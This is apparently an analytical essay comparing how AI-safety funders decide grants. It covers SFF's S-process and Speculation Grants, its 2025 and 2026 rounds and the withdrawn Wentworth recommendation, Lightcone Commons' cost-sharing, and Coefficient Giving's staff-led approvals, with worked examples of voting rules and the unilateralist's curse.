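| Ben's favourite | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Cara's favourite | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Shared choice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | $0 | $50,000 |

Under the S-process, Ana gives $1,000 to her favourite project on each of her 50 turns, because she scores it 5 and the project all three evaluators like only 3. Ben and Cara also give all their money to their own favourites, so the shared project gets nothing. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's final threshold of 2.9, only the shared project is funded, and $100,000 is left over.

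Which result is better depends on why Ben and Cara gave Ana's favourite a 0. If they don't know the subject, Ana's judgement is the only useful one and averaging would discard it. This matters for research that only a few people can assess. But if they looked closely and found a serious flaw, the S-process lets Ana ignore their objection.

The result can even be worse by every evaluator's own standards. Suppose the shared choice could use all $150,000 and still be worth 3 per dollar. In thousands of dollars, Ana would value that outcome at 3 × 150 = 450. She values the S-process result at 5 × 50 = 250, because she thinks the other $100,000 does no good. Ben and Cara would get the same totals. Yet none of them would move their own money alone, since each dollar would go from a use they value at 5 to one they value at 3. They would have to agree in the meetings to move their money together.

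Mowshowitz also discussed at length a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides, and they may be optimistic by mistake. Suppose a project is worth 2, and each evaluator's estimate has an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three estimates will be about 2.8 on average, and the highest of twelve about 3.6. Adding evaluators therefore inflates the highest estimate, even though it makes the average more accurate. Discussion should reduce the error if someone has found the flaw and can persuade the most optimistic evaluator.

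Mowshowitz thought that one project the 2021 evaluators funded, on AI objectives at the Foresight Institute, was actively harmful, but he could not stop it. The software treated a project that an evaluator found dangerous the same as one they found mediocre, so he suggested allowing negative values. The rules had originally let a single evaluator keep a grant off the public list, but not block the grant itself. The evaluators unanimously gave up this power because not using it would have looked like endorsing the grant.

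The S-process is sounder in one respect than averaging raw scores, which works only if everyone means the same thing by a 3. The algorithm compares Ana's ratings only with her other ratings, so it doesn't matter if she rates more harshly than Ben.

The S-process also gives evaluators a reason to understate their enthusiasm. Suppose Ana and Ben each have $50,000 and both like a project that can use $50,000. Ana rates it 5 and her next choice 4, while Ben rates it 4 and his next choice 3. If both are honest, each pays half and has $25,000 left for their next choice. If Ana instead reports a 3 for the shared project, Ben pays for all of it, so her next choice gets $50,000 and his gets nothing.

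SFF relies on trust to prevent this. Mowshowitz believed that everyone in 2021 tried to report their real views, and an evaluator who went too far risked a smaller budget and no further invitations. In 2026 he still thought it was possible to game the system somewhat, but not without being obvious.

### The 2025 round

SFF's published results show which evaluators directed the money. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommendations, well above the $10–20 million the fund had expected. Six evaluators worked on a Main Track, three more on a Freedom Track for protecting liberty from concentrated power, and another three on a Fairness Track for spreading AI's benefits and control over AI more widely. Evaluators could support projects outside their own track, and often did.

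| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,014,000 |
| FAR AI, a safety research nonprofit | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
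| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $0 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| AI & Democracy Foundation | $0 | $0 | $195,000 | $0 | $195,000 |

Of the 88 recommendations on the list, 30 drew all their money from a single track. MIRI received 97% of its total from the Freedom Track, partly because the conflict-of-interest rule barred two of the six Main Track evaluators from funding it. These were Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive. The lopsided split therefore doesn't necessarily show extreme disagreement among the evaluators.

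These figures show who funded a project, so they can miss evaluators who liked it but didn't fund it. Once the Freedom Track evaluators had given MIRI a lot of money, every evaluator had less reason to give it more, and a Main Track evaluator who also liked MIRI could spend elsewhere. The formal objections are clearer evidence of disagreement. At least two evaluators publicly disendorsed a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio, and at least one objected to $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology, but both recommendations stood.

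Tallinn's trust in particular evaluators seems to have mattered as much as their enthusiasm. The Freedom Track's three evaluators directed $13.99 million, or about $4.7 million per evaluator, compared with about $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. SFF had expected the Freedom and Fairness Tracks to direct $2–4 million each. Some of the gap may come from how much the evaluators wanted to spend, but an applicant whose only supporter was on the Freedom Track was probably much better off than one whose only supporter was on another track.

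The Synthetic Mean in the table is a simulated evaluator that SFF includes alongside the real ones. SFF creates it by averaging the curves of all the real evaluators, giving each person equal influence. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cara, its value would be 1.67 for each favourite and 3 for the shared choice. A $50,000 budget for the Synthetic Mean would fund the shared choice in full.

This is a step towards a change Mowshowitz proposed after the 2021 round, to fund first any project that most evaluators would fund on their own. In 2025 the Synthetic Mean accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. FAR AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received about $1.5 million of this between them. Projects with broad approval can therefore receive substantial funding, although most of the budget still depends on the enthusiasm of individual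 evaluators.

Wentworth, Lorell and Payor are the only recipients listed under a person's own name. Together they received $690,000, or 2% of the total, all through fiscal sponsors. Each got money from both the Main Track and the Freedom Track, so at least two evaluators backed each of them, although SFF's rule allows a single enthusiastic evaluator to fund an individual.

The headline total also includes about $9.7 million (28%) in matching pledges, which recipients might never get because Tallinn pays them only as other donors give. Apart from an earlier $215,000, everything recommended for MIRI was a matching pledge, and MIRI had to raise $1,392,000 elsewhere by the end of 2025 to collect the full amount. Applicants chose their own matching rates. The Flourishing Future Foundation had to raise $90,000 to claim its $270,000, while the Centre for the Governance of AI had to raise nearly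 $2.8 million to claim $696,000.

The algorithm gave a boost to applicants who accepted a matching pledge, because it also counted the effect of the outside donations. The pledges make recipients less dependent on Tallinn, which is one of their purposes. But they suit organisations with a donor base much better than a researcher few donors know.

### Speculation Grants as a first endorsement

An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund normally needs one supporter before the evaluators have to consider the application. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 people, called Speculators, with a combined budget of about $20 million. Each can award a Speculation Grant, a fast grant that also guarantees the applicant a place in the next main round. The evaluators can admit an application without a Speculation Grant, but rarely do.

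Each speculator decides alone which grants to make. In its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, SFF warns that these grants may not match its own long-term vision. A Speculation Grant is therefore one person's endorsement, backed with Tallinn's money. Convincing one person is easier than convincing a committee, but the applicant still has to interest someone on a fairly short list.

A Speculation Grant counts towards the final award. If a Speculator gives $*Y* and the main round then recommends $*Z*, the applicant receives a further $*Z* − $*Y*, or nothing if *Y* is larger. Wentworth had already been granted $200,000 when the main round recommended $258,000 for him, so he received another $58,000. Payor had a Speculation Grant of $210,000 and a main-round recommendation of $202,000, so he kept the $210,000 and received nothing more. The same happened to six other recipients, and the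 excess came to $0.59 million in all.

A small Speculation Grant is enough to qualify an applicant for consideration. Of the 88 recommendations in 2025, 82 list a Speculation Grant, and just over half of those grants were for $40,000 or less. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, got $10,000 from a Speculator and then a total recommendation of $336,000.

Speculators have an incentive to fund what the main round's evaluators will value. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives the example of Alice, who has a budget of $200,000 and awards $50,000 of it. The evaluators later judge the grant's value relative to the best dollar in the round. If they value it at $33,000, and Tallinn sets aside three times the total assessed value of the Speculation Grants to refill budgets, Alice gets back $99,000, which brings her budget to $249,000. She would break even at a valuation of about $16,700.

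This rewards Speculators for finding good projects early and penalises careless favours to friends. But a Speculator who wants a bigger budget must also guess what other people will think. If Alice funds an unusual project that only she can appreciate, her budget will shrink, though she is free to accept that. At least five of the nine publicly named evaluators in 2025 were also on the list of Speculators SFF published that year, so the same person may give a project its first endorsement and evaluate it later. SFF leaves out an evaluator's own ratings when it settles their budget as a Speculator, but they can still fund the same project again in the main round.

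In its announcement for 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) states that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. This figure covers only applications that reached the evaluators, and a Speculation Grant is the usual way of reaching them. Granted AI (2026), a website that lists grants, misreports the figure when it claims that SFF awards Speculation Grants "automatically to over 95% of applicants".

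Suppose 1,000 people apply, Speculators support 200 of them, and the evaluators admit another eight. Then 96% of the 208 evaluated applications have a Speculation Grant, but only 20% of all applicants received one. SFF's announcement does not include the number of applications that fail at this stage, so the true acceptance rate could be much higher or lower than 20%, and the 95% figure does not help estimate it.

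### Insiders and hearsay in 2021

SFF recommended $9.6 million in grants in its 2021 round, and Mowshowitz was one of six evaluators. SFF has no formal link to effective altruism, but he found that most of the money went to organisations with an explicit connection to the movement. He listed ten tips for getting funded, describing what worked without approving of it, and one was to associate with insiders as long as this didn't create a clear conflict of interest.

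Insiders already had an advantage before evaluation began, because they knew that SFF existed and roughly what its evaluators wanted to hear. Mowshowitz thought that many worthwhile organisations failed to apply, and that SFF should seek them out. He brought in one himself, an Indian branch of the grant programme Emergent Ventures, because he admired its founder's ability to pick talented people. That helped a group outside the movement, but it too depended on an evaluator already knowing and respecting someone.

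Evaluators were also short of time, and they could judge applicants much faster if they or a trusted friend knew them. They often relied on impressions formed long before the round. If anyone investigated an applicant, it was usually one evaluator for a few hours, and others copied the result. Mowshowitz wrote that some six- and seven-figure grants had "remarkably little" behind them.

For example, Ought, a nonprofit developing AI research tools, at first seemed harmful to him. He didn't know the team, and he noticed that much of the support for Ought came from people who did. He asked an acquaintance to explain the project, decided that it was probably worthwhile, and stopped opposing it, though parts of it still confused him. He later worried that he had wrongly turned down another applicant, PrivateARPA, because he had relied too much on other people's impressions.

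Evaluators also gave well-connected applicants the benefit of the doubt, because they expected these applicants to avoid embarrassing or dangerous behaviour. If nobody in the room could defend an applicant, even a vague doubt about their competence could greatly reduce their chances.

Some evaluators had heard that ALLFED, a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a nuclear war or similar disaster, was careless with evidence. The one concrete complaint was that ALLFED had averaged several estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war without lowering the result to account for the years in which no war had happened, and had not changed the figure when someone pointed this out. Mowshowitz redid the calculation and still found the project well worth funding. The evaluators funded it, though he thought the complaint probably made a difference.

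ALLFED at first maintained that its original method already accounted for the missing wars. Its founder, David Denkenberger, later spent several hours discussing the problem with Mowshowitz, and ALLFED revised its estimate. Mowshowitz concluded that ALLFED had acted in good faith. The rumour led to a real check in this case, but they settled the matter after the money had been allocated.

Being close to an evaluator could also cost an applicant money. Mowshowitz had to abstain on Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, because he wrote there often and had friends on the team. He believed this cost Lightcone a good deal of money. The S-process makes such losses larger than many other rules would. If Ana had to abstain on her favourite in the earlier example, its grant would fall from $50,000 to nothing. The best position for an applicant is to have one or more evaluators who know and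 respect their work but are not friends.

Mowshowitz is a critic of effective altruism, and he admitted that some of his descriptions of the other evaluators' motives were uncharitable, though he also praised their effort and honesty. Many of the strongest projects in the field have close ties to the movement, so the concentration of money does not by itself prove favouritism. His account of how little time each application got is harder to dismiss, because it also describes his own work.

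At the time, the evaluators also had more money than they knew how to spend. Mowshowitz said that any one of them, given the whole budget, would have returned a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore mostly had to seem better than nothing to one evaluator, and a good reputation helped. By 2026 he would gladly have directed far more money than the round had, so applicants competed with each other much more directly.

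### Over 200 applications and a nominal 30 hours

In the 2026 round, Mowshowitz had more than 200 applications to evaluate after the Speculators had filtered out the rest. SFF nominally asked each evaluator for 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application if none of that time went to meetings. He spent more than that, as he had in previous rounds, and was already familiar with many of the applicants. He still felt "starved for time" and described the process as under a lot of strain.

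He also linked to a harsher assessment, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by Zach, another evaluator, who was serving for the first time. Zach had to score his interest in 150 to 200 applications in about an hour, or roughly 20 seconds each. He thought that he had not read any application in full, because they were so long, and that evaluators often worked from AI summaries. He also complained that software bugs had deleted some of his changes.

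Some evaluators apparently misunderstood their own curves. One experienced evaluator's inputs implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. After Zach questioned this, the evaluator raised the limit for some applicants. A commenter who thought he might be that evaluator said the figure had made more sense in context, but he endorsed the post as a whole. Such mistakes worry Zach because the algorithm turns the curves directly into dollar amounts. An evaluator who asked for a specific sum would notice more easily if it was wrong.

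Ethan, who runs the company that operates SFF, replied with several corrections. There were about 200 proposals, compared with about 120 in 2025, but evaluators had to form an opinion on only 50 of them and could divide the work. The team found four damaged notes in its records and offered to restore them. A shorter form would be easier for applicants, but he expected it to attract more low-effort applications, which would distract from the good ones.

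His corrections make the workload lighter, but it is still heavy. If an evaluator spent 30 hours solely on 50 applications, each would get 36 minutes. That may be enough for an organisation the evaluator has followed for years, but it is barely enough to understand an unknown researcher's technical proposal, let alone check it. The evaluator therefore has a strong reason to ask whether anyone they trust knows the researcher.

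Zach did not think the resulting grants were bad. He guessed they achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and he regarded most of the faults as poor execution. Mowshowitz thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid but remained positive about the process overall. Both hoped Lightcone Commons would do better. Mowshowitz pointed out that evaluators there can ignore subjects outside their expertise.

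Another problem is that nobody at SFF is responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by the same critic, contrasts this with a foundation, whose staff can keep track of a project, advise it and promise it future support. A commenter replied that three to six evaluators usually return each year, and that paid staff and the Speculators also provide continuity. Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson, three of the six people named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), were evaluators again in 2025. Returning evaluators remember earlier applicants, but this also gives their old impressions more influence.

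Habryka, commenting on a draft of the same post, argued that foundations have a weakness too. Their staff share a reputation, so they tend to present a united front to the donor, whereas SFF's evaluators come from different backgrounds and criticise each other's recommendations in front of him. The critic was not fully convinced, since evaluators who compete for a budget also have reason to tell the donor what he wants to hear. Mowshowitz's experience in 2021 gives both views some support. Criticism changed some decisions, but he was aware that it was Tallinn's money and that Tallinn would decide whom to invite again.

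## Who may block a grant: the 2026 Survival and Flourishing round and Lightcone Commons

An SFF evaluator who thinks a project is harmful can argue against it and publicly disendorse it, but can't stop another evaluator from funding it. The Foresight Institute got its 2021 grant this way, despite Mowshowitz's objections. But in 2026 the company that runs SFF stopped some grants that evaluators had recommended, and the donors withdrew another after SFF had announced it. Lightcone Commons, which opened the same year, gives nobody the power to block grants made with other people's money.

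### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse arises when the most optimistic evaluator decides whether a project is funded, and how much harm it does depends on how many supporters a project needs. Suppose twelve evaluators, the number SFF had in 2026, each estimate a project's value with an independent, bell-curve error whose standard deviation is 1, and support the project if their estimate is above zero. If a harmful project has a true value of -1 and a worthwhile one +1, each evaluator has a 16% chance of supporting the harmful project and the same chance of not supporting the worthwhile one.

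| Rule | Chance of funding the harmful project | Chance of funding the worthwhile project |
|---|---|---|
| One supporter is enough | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| Three supporters needed | 29% | Nearly 100% |
| Seven supporters needed | 0.1% | 99% |
| Any evaluator can veto | Nearly 0% | 13% |

A veto has the same problem in reverse. The most pessimistic evaluator decides, so most of the worthwhile projects are rejected. Requiring a few supporters looks much better than either extreme.

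The example makes the two middle rules look better than they are, though, because it assumes that all twelve evaluators understand every project equally well and make independent errors. If only one of them can follow a piece of technical research, the others' lack of support is only weak evidence against it, and a rule requiring three supporters would reject the research however good it was. If all twelve have heard the same false rumour, counting votes won't correct it. SFF's evaluators also have limited budgets, so they fund a project only if they prefer it to their other options, which should keep the real figure for harmful projects well below 87%.

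### $63 million, half of it from one track

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published its main 2026 recommendations on 30 September and later revised them. By 15 October, according to Manifund, they totaled $63.13 million across 115 grants. Moskovitz had joined Tallinn as a donor for this round. The table compares the results with the estimates and evaluator numbers SFF gave when it announced the round.

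| Track | Evaluators | Estimate | Recommended | Average per evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10–20M | $13.49M | $2.2M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4M | $31.22M | $10.4M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4M | $8.02M | $2.7M |
| Synthetic Mean | | | $10.40M | |
| Total | 12 | $14–28M | $63.13M | |

SFF's totals normally exceed its estimates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* covers eleven rounds from 2019 to 2024, and most exceeded their estimates while none fell short. SFF also made its 2026 estimate when Tallinn was the only donor. Moskovitz's $29.03 million explains much of the gap between the estimate and the total, although Tallinn's $34.10 million alone would have exceeded the top of the estimated range.

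It is harder to explain why the Freedom Track came in at nearly eight times its upper estimate. Its three evaluators directed about half of all the money, and each could fund a large organisation's whole request alone, so one person's mistake could cost much more than in earlier rounds. But the share of the Synthetic Mean, the simulated evaluator that averages everyone's views, also rose from about 10% in 2025 to 16%, which gave broadly liked projects a somewhat better chance.

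### Nine organisations and a misunderstood veto

Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF, holds itself responsible for the effects of the grants it helps to make, so it reserves the right to refuse a grant. It is most likely to do so when it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. In 2026, SFC set up an Advisory Organizations Panel for cases where people disagreed about that balance.

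According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC invited organisations that it trusted and had previously recommended for funding or worked with to join the panel. Nine accepted, and SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants. They could give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, and add comments. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

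SFC usually tells evaluators and Speculators how many positive and negative opinions a grant received. Only its staff and the donors see what each organisation wrote.

SFC at first told evaluators and Speculators that the panel would vote on grants and could approve or veto them. It now says this was a miscommunication caused by internal confusion, and that the panel was only ever advisory. Ethan Ashkie, SFC's chief executive, took responsibility for the error.

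On 9 September Ashkie also admitted wider problems with the round. In the passage Manifund quotes, he wrote that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators", and that SFC had not facilitated some applications that evaluators recommended, though he did not say how many. Manifund describes the panel as a response to these problems, and SFC used the panel's opinions when deciding which 2026 grants to refuse. The misunderstanding about the veto was therefore probably one of the problems Ashkie meant.

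SFC kept the veto even though the panel is called advisory. Before 2026, an applicant needed one enthusiastic evaluator and a willing donor. Now the applicant also needs SFC not to object, and SFC may consult nine other organisations before deciding.

It makes sense to ask organisations that work in the same area, because they may know that a project is reckless or would undermine existing work when a part-time evaluator with hundreds of applications does not. But these organisations also compete for the same money. SFF recommended $919,000 for FAR AI in 2025, for example. This doesn't mean that FAR AI's opinions were self-interested, but outsiders can't tell from the procedure whether they were.

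The secrecy makes this worse. An evaluator who learns that a project received two positive opinions and five negative ones can't tell whether the five found a specific danger, dislike the applicant or all heard the same story. The applicant also can't easily answer an objection they haven't seen. Organisations will speak more freely about people they may have to work with if their own names stay private. Sharing the objections without the names would fix much of the problem, though in a small field people might still guess who wrote them.

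SFC has also said it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. The first rule is fairly clear, but the second depends on SFC's prediction of how the public will react and could exclude a lot of work. Tallinn's own priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, and a public campaign for any of these is likely to make some people angry. A cautious administrator could turn down an effective campaign for that reason.

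SFC expects to decline AI-related grants and consult the panel more often if AI makes the world more chaotic, and less often if things calm down.

### The withdrawn recommendation to John Wentworth

John Wentworth is an independent researcher who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. His work had many supporters. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report listed a $50,000 grant to him among the most exciting of its round, and SFF recommended $258,000 for him in 2025. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) named him among the major contributors to research on AI systems that accept correction. Harms gave him no prize so that the limited money would go to recent work by less established people.

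Harms published that list on 30 September, the same day SFF recommended another grant to Wentworth. On 3 October SFF withdrew the recommendation. SFF said, as quoted by Manifund, that after the announcement it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that it found "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the donors would not pay the rest of the recommended money. The quoted passage does not identify the statements, so readers cannot judge from it whether the decision was fair.

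The round's total fell by about $1.4 million in the two weeks to 15 October. The withdrawal happened in that period, but SFF had warned that it might also change other recommendations, so the drop does not show how much Wentworth lost.

The Future of Life Institute once explained a similar decision in more detail. It turned down a grant to the foundation behind the Swedish newspaper *Nya Dagbladet* after learning through further checks that the newspaper had endorsed "ethnopluralism", which the institute considered blatantly inconsistent with its core values. Outsiders can judge the decision because the institute named its objection. Like SFF, the institute changed its mind late. It had already sent the foundation a signed letter of intent for $100,000, but had not paid anything.

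Donors are entitled to decide whom they support, and few people would want a funder to ignore everything it learns after announcing a grant. But late withdrawals do harm even when they are justified. A researcher may already have turned down a job or hired someone. Other grantees may also become more careful about what they say in public, particularly if they have to guess what could lose them their funding. Endorsements of Wentworth's research did not protect him, because SFF was objecting to something other than his research.

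### How Lightcone Commons splits the bill

Habryka's team at Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop SFF's software, built Lightcone Commons as a neutral platform for donors who may strongly disagree with each other. According to the Lightcone Commons site, funders often "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees" because they care more about publicity than results. The platform therefore gives donors and evaluators no way to block each other's grants.

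Each donor decides which evaluators to follow, and can also fund projects directly or bring in their own evaluator. Donors can see all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit money. On top of their grants, they pay a 5% fee (3% to Lightcone Commons and 2% to the evaluators), with discounts for very large donors.

When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one is willing to bring the project's funding up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

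| Donors' total budgets | First donor pays | Second donor pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| First donor's is twice as large | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| Second donor's is twice as large | $33,333 | $116,667 | $150,000 |

The project gets $150,000 in every case. Without coordination, the two donors might have paid $250,000 between them, or each might have waited for the other to give first. Sharing the cost also leaves a donor who likes a popular project with money for something else.

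The project receives the higher of the two limits rather than their average, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too. A third donor who thinks the project is dangerous can only decline to contribute, which leaves the grant at $150,000. If this donor persuades the second not to contribute, the grant falls to $100,000, all paid by the first. To stop the grant completely, an opponent has to dissuade every willing donor.

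A few people do have some control. Habryka can refuse to send a grant through Lightcone's charity or company, but the donor can then pay the recipient directly. He also chooses the evaluators, except for those whom donors bring with them. Each donor has to approve their final allocation before a round can close, so a donor could delay the round by refusing, though Habryka could then remove them from it. He mostly controls who takes part, whereas SFC can also refuse particular grants.

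Donors can also give chosen people, called direct grantors, a budget to spend immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. Direct grants help people who can't wait for a round to finish, but they may leave no time for anyone to raise a concern. Donors can require a manual review or a simple checklist for each grant, or let the money go out without review.

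In July, Habryka expected the first round to total $15–25 million, but by November the figure on the site was about $45 million. By the middle of that month, Lightcone Commons had settled the grants and posted a report on them. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, announced that the donors had together granted it $275,000. The second round is due to close in mid-December, and Lightcone Commons now aims to run one every month.

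### What Lightspeed Grants cost to run

Lightcone Infrastructure had tried something similar in 2023 with Lightspeed Grants, funded mainly by Tallinn. Lightcone budgeted $5 million at first and promised an answer within 60 days, or 14 for urgent requests. It received about 600 requests for a total of around $150 million. Habryka thought that $15–20 million of this met the standard he had used at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund, and that he might have found another $5–10 million with more time. The recommended grants totaled $9.62 million, which SFF included in its own total for the second half of 2023.

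Five evaluators received $20,000 each. Running the round also took about eight months of staff time, much of it Habryka's. He drew no salary, but estimated that his time was worth roughly $700,000 a year to the organisation. He concluded that Lightcone could not keep running such rounds without about $500,000 a year for operations, and donors were less willing to fund operations than grants. A lawsuit from the bankrupt FTX exchange added to the difficulty.

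The new fees are a sensible answer to this problem. A 5% fee on the Lightspeed round would have raised about $481,000, very close to what Habryka said he needed. On $45 million, the full fee would be $2.25 million, with $1.35 million going to Lightcone and $900,000 to the evaluators. That would average $60,000 for each of the fifteen evaluators confirmed by November. The actual amounts will be lower because of the discounts and the waiver for the Long-Term Future Fund.

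The fees also change the evaluators' incentives. A Lightspeed evaluator earned $20,000 whatever the donors thought of their choices. An evaluator on Lightcone Commons earns $100,000 for directing $5 million, and nothing if no donor follows them. This rewards good judgement if donors can recognise it, but it also rewards agreeing with rich donors. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, worried that the platform could damage his thinking and the other evaluators'. He grew less worried because this had not happened at SFF, but he planned to watch for it.

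### Harmful grants and unpopular ones

SFF's arrangement is safer against a project that could do serious damage, provided that SFC recognises the danger. Donors on Lightcone Commons split the cost of a grant, but the grant can also harm people who have no say in it. If a campaign group discredits AI safety research, for example, other researchers' reputations may suffer and governments may be less willing to listen to them, yet they cannot block the grant. Donors can at least read each other's objections before they pay, which should prevent some mistakes.

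A researcher whom one powerful person dislikes has a better chance with Lightcone Commons, since other donors can still fund them. The site names six donors for the first round, but the four besides Tallinn and Moskovitz planned at launch to give only about $4.3 million in total. If those amounts held, that is less than a tenth of the $45 million. A researcher whom both men refuse to fund could still apply, but would be competing for a small part of the total.

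If the public treats every grant as approval of everything the recipient does and says, donors will want to check recipients' opinions as well as their work. One defender of SFF's process argued that a grant from a single evaluator should not count as broad community support, and that funders think more clearly about what a grant would achieve when nobody treats it as an endorsement. That seems right, but journalists and critics are unlikely to distinguish funding from endorsement, and a donor's name may still be attached to the grant.

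Some people inside Lightcone Commons are also uneasy about having so few checks. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026), one of the platform's evaluators, thought the field might be returning to the freewheeling grantmaking of 2022 and asked which grants had done the most harm then. He wanted a way for people to report concerns that would take account of effects on the whole field. He did not know how to set one up without making people afraid to speak, but thought having none was bad too. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suggested an "AI safety court" to settle allegations that many groups now have to judge separately.

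A court could hear both sides and give reasons, which would be fairer than an anonymous count of negative opinions. But if every funder relied on its verdicts, one wrong decision could shut a person out of the field. For an ordinary request, such as a year's salary for theoretical work, the possible harm is usually small, and even a brief investigation may not be worth the effort. A second opinion is much easier to justify when a project could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. It makes sense to require one before anyone, including a direct grantor, funds such a project.

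## Coefficient Giving and BlueDot Impact: decisions by paid staff

At Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, a full-time employee investigates each project, and a typical AI grant then needs the active approval of one colleague. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that Coefficient helps to fund, also relies on its own staff to decide on grants, most of which are for a few thousand dollars.

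### From first conversation to payment

Coefficient's staff find most grantees themselves. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* divides the work into five stages:

1. Strong interest: An investigator talks to a possible grantee and writes a short note. Senior colleagues must agree before the investigator asks for detailed information.
2. Investigation: The investigator examines the plan, the case for its impact, the likely problems and what the grantee would do with different amounts of money. This usually takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time. Complex grants take four to six months.
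3. Conditional approval: The investigator makes the case in a longer document, and the approvers often decide within two weeks.
4. Formal approval: Coefficient recommends the grant to whoever will pay it, such as Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The payer does the legal checks.
5. Follow-up: The investigator commonly asks for news every six months, and investigates again if the grant is up for renewal.

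The third stage is decisive, since more than 99.5% of the grants that passed it were eventually paid. Most of the exceptions were at the grantee's request. In 2024 the median wait for payment after this stage was 22 days for individuals, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities elsewhere.

Staff often skip the first stage for renewals and for people who have already sent a proposal under an open call. Some senior staff can also spend a small discretionary budget without the standard approval, much like a Speculator at SFF.

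The published process has no step for references. Endorsement probably matters most before the process starts, because staff can only approach people they have heard of. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its investigators often have close ties to the other funders and grantees in their area. It requires each investigator to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict of interest.

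### How much a second signature helps

Coefficient Giving says that in 2026 it cut the number of approvals a grant needs, to speed up decisions and leave more of them to the people who know most about each grant. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so few other applicants can expect such a fast decision.

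The earlier example of a harmful project worth -1 and a worthwhile one worth +1, with the same independent errors, roughly illustrates the effect of each extra signature.

| People who must all approve | Chance of funding the harmful project | Chance of funding the worthwhile project |
|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | 84% |
| Two | 3% | 71% |
| Three | 0.4% | 60% |

Requiring a second signature prevents most of the bad grants, but requiring a third mainly blocks good ones. In practice, the second person reads the investigator's account of the project and will repeat some of the investigator's mistakes, so the true figures for two signatures probably lie between the first two rows of the table.

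If one SFF evaluator dislikes a good project, eleven others can still support it. At Coefficient, the project may depend on one person's judgment if a single investigator covers its subject.

### The 2025 call for technical research

In February 2025, Coefficient Giving, then named Open Philanthropy, opened a call for proposals that was the easiest way for a stranger to reach its technical staff. The organisation planned to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas and indicated which ones the staff preferred.

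| Priority | Areas | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites | 8 | Getting AI agents to misbehave despite their safeguards; testing whether monitoring can restrain an untrustworthy model; studying models that fake good behaviour during training |
| Ordinary | 10 | Making a model forget dangerous knowledge; testing whether models can hide their abilities; benchmarks for methods of understanding a model's inner workings |
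| High bar | 3 | Clearer thinking about the risks of powerful AI; entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence; more transparent kinds of model |

Anyone choosing between areas should avoid the last group, the call advised, and ideally pick a favourite.

Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. It then invited promising applicants to submit a full proposal with a research plan, timeline and budget. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. Larger grants needed more discussion, and staff aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million.

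Applications closed on 15 April, but applicants whom staff had asked to revise their first submission had until July. Staff kept considering full proposals into August and September but raised their bar as they moved to other projects, so the same proposal could have passed in May and failed in September.

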